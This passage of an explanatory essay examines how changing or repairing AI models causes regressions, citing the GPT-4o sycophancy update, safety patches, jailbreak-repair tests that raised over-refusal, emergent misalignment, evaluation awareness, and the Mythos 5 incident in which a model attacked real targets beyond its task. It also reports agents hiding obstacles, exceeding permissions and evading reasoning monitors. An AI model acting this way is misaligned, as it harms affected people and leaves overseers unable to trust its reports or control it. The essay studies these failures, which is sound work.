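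The original model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new model was trained to minimise errors in disparity. Wu and colleagues tested both on disparity. The new model's average error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the original. Within 20 metres, the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond 20 metres it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

They then trained detectors for cars and pedestrians on each model's output, using two designs called Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding real objects without false alarms:

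| Detector | With the original model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Car detection probably got worse because most of the cars were far away, where the new model was less accurate. The drops are only about one point, so chance may explain part of them.

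The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on people farther away, and Wu and colleagues think the new model's noisier data about them made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby people, both detector designs did better with the new model than with the original.

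This repair only partly worked. Point-RCNN scored 34.2 after both changes, about the same as its original 34.4, while Frustum PointNet improved from 43.0 to 46.1. Neither detector was trained on pedestrians more than 20 metres away, whom a moving car also needs to detect.

It is also debatable whether the new model was better. It was better at estimating disparity, but the detectors used distances, which the original model had been trained to get right. A team that had tested distance might have rejected the new model. As with the Mars Polar Lander software, whether the part was good depends on which requirement it is judged against.

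Wu and colleagues suggest standardising what models pass to each other, for example by making a confidence score of 80 per cent always mean the same thing. More recent cases involve several changes to a single language model, whose parts don't pass each other outputs that engineers could standardise.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

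OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one model and tests that. Part of the training uses reward signals, which score the model's answers so that high-scoring answers can be made more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

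Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This would resemble a feature interaction on a telephone network, but the changes need not have affected each other in any complicated way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher:

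- With either new signal alone, the candid answer leads by 3 − 2 = 1 point.
- With both, the flattering answer leads by 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 point.

Each change on its own cuts the winning answer's lead from 3 points to 1, so a team that checked only which answer won would approve both. Measuring the lead would let the team work out the effect of combining them.

OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model's skills and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

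The trial with users was a poor check on this change because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward also favoured answers that users liked. Flattery could therefore raise both scores, which is similar to a common-cause failure.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. Mars Polar Lander also had a requirement that its tests did not cover.

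By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce small updates and their known limitations.

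The evidence for an interaction is still weak. OpenAI's post gives no results from removing one change at a time, the method Abal and colleagues suggested for testing Linux features. If removing only the thumbs-up reward would have stopped the flattery, and adding only that reward would have produced it, then the cause was a single bad change that OpenAI's tests missed.

### Three safety patches that did not combine

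Software companies release small patches between major versions. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, tried to do the same for language models. Their patch is a set of 50 learned lists of numbers, which the model processes as if they were words at the start of every prompt. The model does not change. For Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, a patch takes up 4.7 megabytes and the model about 13 gigabytes.

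Training a patch requires a safer model for it to imitate. Arif and colleagues first adjust the patch until the patched model gives answers like the safer model's. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the original, and adjust the patch to make the safer model's answer more likely.

They trained patches for three problems:

- **Toxic language.** The training prompts were ones that tend to produce toxic replies. On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut the share of prompts with a toxic reply from 55 per cent to zero.
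- **Gender bias.** The training used 1,000 prompts designed to bring out assumptions about gender and work. On the same model, the patch cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 34 per cent to under 1 per cent.
- **Harmful requests.** The training used harmful requests and safe refusals. Arif and colleagues tested this patch by itself on three other models, where it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 70 per cent to zero.

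They then looked for a way to use all three patches on Llama-2-7B. In one version, they trained a patch on the three problems in sequence. In another, they stacked separate patches, leaving the earlier ones fixed. In the last, they merged three independently trained patches by averaging their numbers. The results were:

| Patches | Prompts with a toxic reply | Sentences with gendered words | Safe replies to harmful requests |
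|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Trained in sequence | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Merged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

Merging removed nearly all the benefits. This is not very surprising, since the average of two good solutions can be bad. If one route passes a lake on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the water. Arif and colleagues say that the merged patch made replies to harmful requests worse than having no patch, but there were only 77 requests, so the difference between 8 and 10 per cent is about two requests.

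The other two methods worked for the later problems but mostly undid the first repair. In this experiment, the toxicity patch had cut toxic replies to 43 per cent of prompts, but the figure rose to 85 per cent after training on the other two problems. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which in software terms is a regression.

The toxicity measure is severe, because a prompt counts as toxic if even one of 25 replies is toxic. If 5 per cent of replies were toxic and each prompt carried the same risk, the share of prompts that counted would be

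1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent. The model was therefore probably not giving toxic replies most of the time. Still, the measure shows a large loss between 43 and 85 per cent.

Combining two patches went better. Arif and colleagues placed the toxicity and bias patches one after the other, with a separator between them, and no prompt produced a toxic reply in either order. This is weak evidence about combining patches, because the bias patch alone had also reduced toxic replies to zero. The order did affect bias. Only 6 per cent of sentences had gendered words when the toxicity patch came first, compared with 28 per cent when the bias patch came first and 34 per cent without any patch. Similarly, whether the same hazards at the railway crossing stayed removed or came back depended on which repairs were chosen.

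The patches could also affect a model's general knowledge. The toxicity patch lowered the scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by less than a point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but it lowered Aya-23-8B's score from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent.

The refusal results have a different weakness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful ones. The patched models' fluency scores matched the safer models' to four decimal places, as would be expected if both gave the same stock refusal. Harmless requests are also needed to test whether a patch makes a model refuse only harmful ones.

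### What happens around a repaired failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test for this. They started with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. They ran 15,314 prompts on eight freely available models, then selected 50 clear failures for each model, 400 in all, and checked them by hand.

Another AI model wrote 29 similar prompts for each failure. Nineteen are harmful like the original but differ in wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five have the same structure as the original but ask for something harmless, and five use the same alarming words in a harmless question. For example, if the failure was an answer about how to silence a pistol, the repaired model should refuse a misspelt version of that request but still explain why some countries restrict silencers.

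They tested four kinds of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is running in order to push it towards refusing. The method called AST pushes on every prompt, while CAST pushes only if the prompt looks harmful. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the push to suit the prompt. Averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
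|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

Someone who looked only at the harmful prompts would choose AST, which made the models refuse almost half of the harmless ones.

A test of general ability could miss this kind of damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model refused rose by 26 points. On Mistral-7B with AdaSteer, the model refused only 4 per cent of the harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by almost 12 points. Engineers who repair a model therefore need to test both its responses to prompts similar to those the repair targets and its general abilities.

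A method's results on one model also poorly predicted its results on another. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AST refused few harmless prompts but missed more than a third of the harmful ones. AlphaSteer, which had been the most selective method on average, refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

Some of the repairs were fairly precise. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and 5.8 per cent of the harmless ones, although its MMLU score fell by about 5 points. The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer mistaken refusals.

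Canesse and colleagues leave it to future work to study how several repairs interfere with each other. Their results also cover steering but not retraining, which can have side effects far from the original change, as in emergent misalignment.

### Mixed results for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 in two versions, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

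An omission like this can defeat other safeguards. Suppose an agent has to update a price list but cannot find the file with the new prices. If it says so, someone can supply the file. But if it fills in the old prices and reports that the job is done, the person checking the work has no reason to look for a problem.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Because this fix is outside the model, it may not help people who use the model in other products. The results also don't show that the improvement in workplace tasks caused the omissions. Separate changes between the two model generations could have produced the improvement and the omissions.

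SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, found another regression when it tested Astra before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions with different safeguards. Some had OpenAI's separate filters for biological content switched off, so that the testers could see what the model itself would refuse. Without the filters, earlier models had refused requests for help with evading biological screening, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them.

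SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. Defence in depth worked here because the filters compensated for the model's weak refusals. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would not have noticed that one layer had stopped working.

Some users noticed a different kind of decline. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged Astra very intelligent but poor at working out what a user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. These are impressions, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a reason to take them seriously.

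### Fixes that held, and how common the failures are

Large improvements can also persist when a model changes in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though OpenAI had also made it much more capable.

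The same model did get worse in another respect. OpenAI found that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers told it to try. A company whose safety case relied on those monitors would have to revise that case, even though the model broke fewer rules.

Arif and colleagues had some success training a single patch to reduce both toxicity and bias. The patched model gave toxic replies to 1.6 per cent of prompts and used gendered words in 12 per cent of sentences. Patches trained on only one problem did better on that problem, but the joint patch improved every measure compared with the unpatched model. It also did best on a measure of hidden bias, which compares how likely the model is to choose female and male words. But developers can only train for both problems together if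 they know about both in advance, and safety problems often turn up one at a time.

None of these cases shows how often an improvement makes an AI system worse. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that it could happen, and Canesse and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to reveal damage. Arif and colleagues' worst result came from crudely merging patches on an old, small model. The GPT-4o update became well known because users could see that something was wrong, but a company may never publish, or even notice, a decline that users can't see.

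Studies of bug fixes start from a large set of fixes and count how many went wrong. The closest equivalent for AI models comes from OpenAI, which said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the only one OpenAI withdrew, the failure rate was 20 per cent. But with only five updates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent, and an update can do harm without being bad enough to withdraw.

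AI companies could produce a much better estimate. OpenAI already tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so its records might show how often changes that passed individually failed together.

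## Where engineering lessons hold and fail for trained neural networks

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that people who feared extinction from AI had rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields. He thought this was one of the dumbest mistakes such smart people had ever made. A year later he urged the field to "actually write a damn specification", meaning hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in each application and how much error people could accept.

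Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who counts himself among the people Achiam was criticising, answered in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they could predict its performance from the tolerances of its components. They designed tests to produce a lot of data, because an unexpected reading can reveal a misunderstanding even if the device passes.

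Byrnes doubts that anyone could write a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A sensor's specification might require a measurement every few milliseconds, within a set noise limit. But suppose someone wants an AGI to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AGI would be valuable largely because it could do things that nobody had described.

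Developers might instead specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a clever AGI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AGI follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules. Either way, developers would still have to show that the AGI will obey, and nobody knows how to do that.

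Byrnes still wants AI companies to use the engineering practices he describes, which he regards as the minimum for anything that must work the first time in a new situation. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and he likewise expects no second attempt with the first AGIs that could seize power. He blames AI companies for racing ahead without these practices.

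One reader who broadly agreed pointed out that much of the safety work on today's chatbots does consist of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models improve. OpenAI's Model Spec is one example. Such a document is useful, and OpenAI can train a model towards it and test the result. But nobody can calculate from the numbers inside the network whether the model will comply, as a bridge designer can calculate whether a design will carry the required load.

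Another reader recommended Leveson's STAMP because it lets engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent without specifying every action. This approach works best for limits that people can enforce from outside the network. For example, engineers can build a reliable switch that cuts the power to a data centre without understanding the AI inside, but somebody still has to know when to use it.

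### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer who fine-tunes a network, meaning trains it further to change its behaviour, has no boundary to work within, unlike an engineer replacing a valve. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly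 wrong answers.

Researchers tested the resulting models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made a model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

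The size of the effect varies greatly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight freely available models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model behaves badly at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, their score is

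Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, the scores stayed near zero, so the bad answers were responsible.

The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging. But the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its result. Ministral lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

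The same experiment shows that a short test can miss the damage. On average, the eight models trained on the insecure code data gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most researchers use. But on the longer test, discrimination increased by 0.18 on the scale above.

### Datasets as components

The closest thing to a component in a trained model may be a dataset. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, uses many datasets, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that these datasets also teach accidental associations. When someone asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question had triggered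 a habit of correcting people.

Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for such failures by combining features of prompts and keeping the combinations that work. When it searched for unjustified contradictions, 52 per cent of its final prompts succeeded on Haiku 4.5 and 9 per cent on the larger Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would meet the problem far less often, because the program selected these prompts for causing it.

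They could also trace many failures in Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. The cause was often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset or an interaction between two. Defenders of part-by-part work can fairly say that developers should therefore inspect their datasets together, as telephone engineers compared feature descriptions. But the datasets have no contracts stating when their examples apply. A model has to infer, for instance, that examples of correcting people apply only when the person is wrong.

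### Finding a behaviour inside the network

Wang and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that a network can be at least partly separated into components. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler patterns. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see its effect.

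Ten patterns had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which the test of 44 prompts detected nothing. Developers could use it as an early warning, at least for this known problem.

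Editing such patterns can repair a model only partly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty, along a direction found in the original model, reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, so the training had left some of the model's internal structure intact.

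Researchers can't assume, however, that removing the same direction will repair every damaged model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions linked to misalignment in copies of one model trained on different data. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, that model became more misaligned. An engineer with a plant's drawings can find the same valve in every plant built to that design, but someone repairing a network may have to find the fault again after each new round of training.

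### Repairing a model by training it again

Because a network learns its behaviour, the usual repair is more training, which can be surprisingly easy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1 per cent of its answers were then misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent. But the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully correcting the original fault.

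Repaired models can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

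Diluting insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar result. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues told the model to format its answers like Python code, the figure was 25 per cent. This casts doubt on results such as those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where only one of six models became significantly misaligned after training on an equal mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat, because a standard test cannot establish whether the other five were fine.

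Training on good data after the bad data worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41 per cent. The repair removed most of the fault, but an incorrect fix can also remove most of a fault.

A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will not learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that otherwise led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time in a certain format. After inoculation, most versions of the model almost never did so without an added instruction. But they often did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction, apparently because the wording was similar enough to bring the behaviour back.

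Asking a model about its values is a poor way to check whether a repair worked. A model that learns to reward hack, meaning to get a high score without doing the task properly, can become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by first training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when asked, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to hack. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting.

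Ideally, developers could teach a model something narrow without the broad effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to do this by testing different schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so a better way may exist.

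### Conditions that the tests left out

One reader told Byrnes that engineers could at least make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a plan for safe cars that covers only a warm, dry indoor track. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time there but fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepted that language models can become very reliable in familiar situations, but noted that nobody had yet built one that resists every jailbreak.

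All engineers face this kind of distribution shift, and they handle it by understanding the system well enough to predict how it will behave outside the test. For example, the solar probe's engineers had to predict how its sensor would behave in the sun's atmosphere because they couldn't test it there before launch. The fishing-trip result shows why this approach is harder with a network. To a person, boredom on a fishing trip and boredom on a road trip are nearly the same subject, so no engineer would have thought to test both.

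Researchers can predict some of these effects, though. Before fine-tuning a model on bad data, Li and colleagues measured how far its representation of each test prompt was from its average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to the training data tended to produce the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harm.

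This is a step towards the kind of prediction Byrnes wants, because the distances are available before fine-tuning starts. But Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best network layer, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's earlier internal activity and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. An aircraft certifier would reject a prediction that left at least half the variation unexplained, but a tester could use it to choose which prompts to try first.

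### Models that recognise a test

AI models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, whereas the touchdown sensors on Mars Polar Lander could not distinguish a test stand from Mars. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

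A model's awareness of being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In its audits, Anthropic tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

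A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it tried to attack them through software they relied on.

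Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models.

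They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the same reasoning accompanied attacks on real targets. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that has recognised a test may act differently once it is in use.

### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which one of Byrnes's readers saw as an advantage. The reader argued that if 99.9 per cent of the copies in a data centre were aligned, keeping the rest in check would be a familiar problem of building a reliable system from unreliable parts.

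As with the elevator channels, this depends on how many failures the copies share. If a model always judges a particular dangerous action to be safe, every copy that reviews the action will approve it. Copies have the same weights, so they probably share more failures than Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

Their failures are not perfectly correlated, however. Mythos 5 had the same challenge in all of AISI's runs and misbehaved in about a fifth of them, because a model's answers involve some chance. That variation helps if several copies must all fail before anything goes wrong. It does not help if any one copy can do the damage. If ten copies took on the same challenge, and each had the 9 in 43 chance of going too far, the chance that at least one would do so is

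1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Reviewers from different model families may add more protection than additional copies of the same model, but their errors can also be correlated. A safeguard that does not use AI, such as a rule that blocks payments above a certain amount, avoids this problem for the actions it covers.

### What is easier than in aviation

A failure that is unlikely in one run becomes likely over many, which makes running many copies dangerous but also helps testers find the failure. One run of AISI's challenge would have missed the problem 79% of the time, while ten runs would have revealed it about 90% of the time. Repeating a test of a language model usually costs little, whereas repeating a test of an aircraft can require building another one.

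Rare faults still take many repeated tests to detect. After the repair with 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the Python instruction was 0.41 per cent. A tester who collected 100 answers would have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned answer, and would need about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. These figures assume that the tester already knows which instruction to use, so easy repetition helps more with measuring a known kind of failure than with discovering an unknown one.

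Investigators can also replay an incident involving a language model. Developers can keep the exact version involved and a record of everything it read and wrote, then restart it just before the mistake, change one detail and run it again many times. Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, and investigators of the Lion Air crash couldn't test what a different warning would have done with the same crew. Websites and people outside the system won't respond the same way twice, so investigators have to simulate them, and the model may then detect that it is in a simulation.

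Withdrawing a bad version of a model is also faster. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the 737 MAX was grounded for more than a year and a half. This works only if the company keeps control of the model, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

An AI company that finds a harmful dataset can even retrain the whole model without it, starting from a version saved before the model learned from that data. If training used the data from the beginning, this may mean repeating the most expensive stage of development.

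A retrained model is also a new product, so a company that retrains to remove one fault cannot assume that its earlier test results still apply. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the inoculation experiment with the same data and settings but different random starting points. With one instruction, some models never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

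### Which lessons carry over

Engineers' advice to retest the whole system after a change applies even more strongly to AI models, because training on car advice can affect answers about robbing banks. The tests should cover ordinary ability, behaviour unrelated to the change, and prompts that resemble the new training data.

The need to review old assumptions when a part gets a larger role also carries over to neural networks. Boeing failed to do this properly when it gave MCAS more power. A model's role can grow without any retraining, for example when a company connects a chatbot to its email system. Its testers may have assumed that a person would read each answer before anything happened. Assumptions also need review when a model becomes more capable but its surroundings stay the same. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the Mythos 5 incident, and AISI has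 since changed this.

Engineers also have to repeat a test if they discover that it was faulty. The Mars Polar Lander team corrected the sensor wiring that had made one of its tests faulty, but did not repeat the test. AI developers likewise have to repeat an important test if they learn that a model recognised it and behaved differently as a result.

Several other practices are useful in a different form:

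| Engineering practice | How it has to change for trained networks |
|---|---|
| Write a detailed specification | Use it to guide training and choose tests, without treating it as proof of how the model will behave |
| Add a test for each repaired fault | Test many similar prompts, and add cues from the data that caused the fault |
| Write contracts between components | Apply them to the filters, permissions and monitors around the model, and assume that the model may break its side |
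| Add redundant safeguards | Use safeguards that work in different ways, and measure how often they fail together |
| Investigate the cause of a failure | Examine the training data as well as the events just before the failure |

Some engineering practices do not yet work for neural networks. An engineer who changes an aircraft's cabin lights can usually show that the change does not affect the engines, and so leave them out of the new tests. A developer has no comparable way to show that fine-tuning did not change a behaviour, although Li and colleagues' distances might one day help to limit the search.

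Safety margins don't transfer well either. A designer can make a beam twice as strong as its expected load requires, because load and strength can both be measured. Developers can train a model on twice as many examples of good behaviour, but they don't know how much this will extend its good behaviour to situations unlike those examples.

Engineers also cannot calculate the risk from a network by inspecting its pieces and combining their failure rates, as they do with a fault tree for an aircraft's power supplies and motors. Wentworth's point about transistors applies here, since every piece can work correctly while the network does something harmful. Engineers can still draw a fault tree for the system around the model, but the model's misbehaviour is a single basic event in that tree, and they have to estimate its probability from tests that the model may distinguish from real use.
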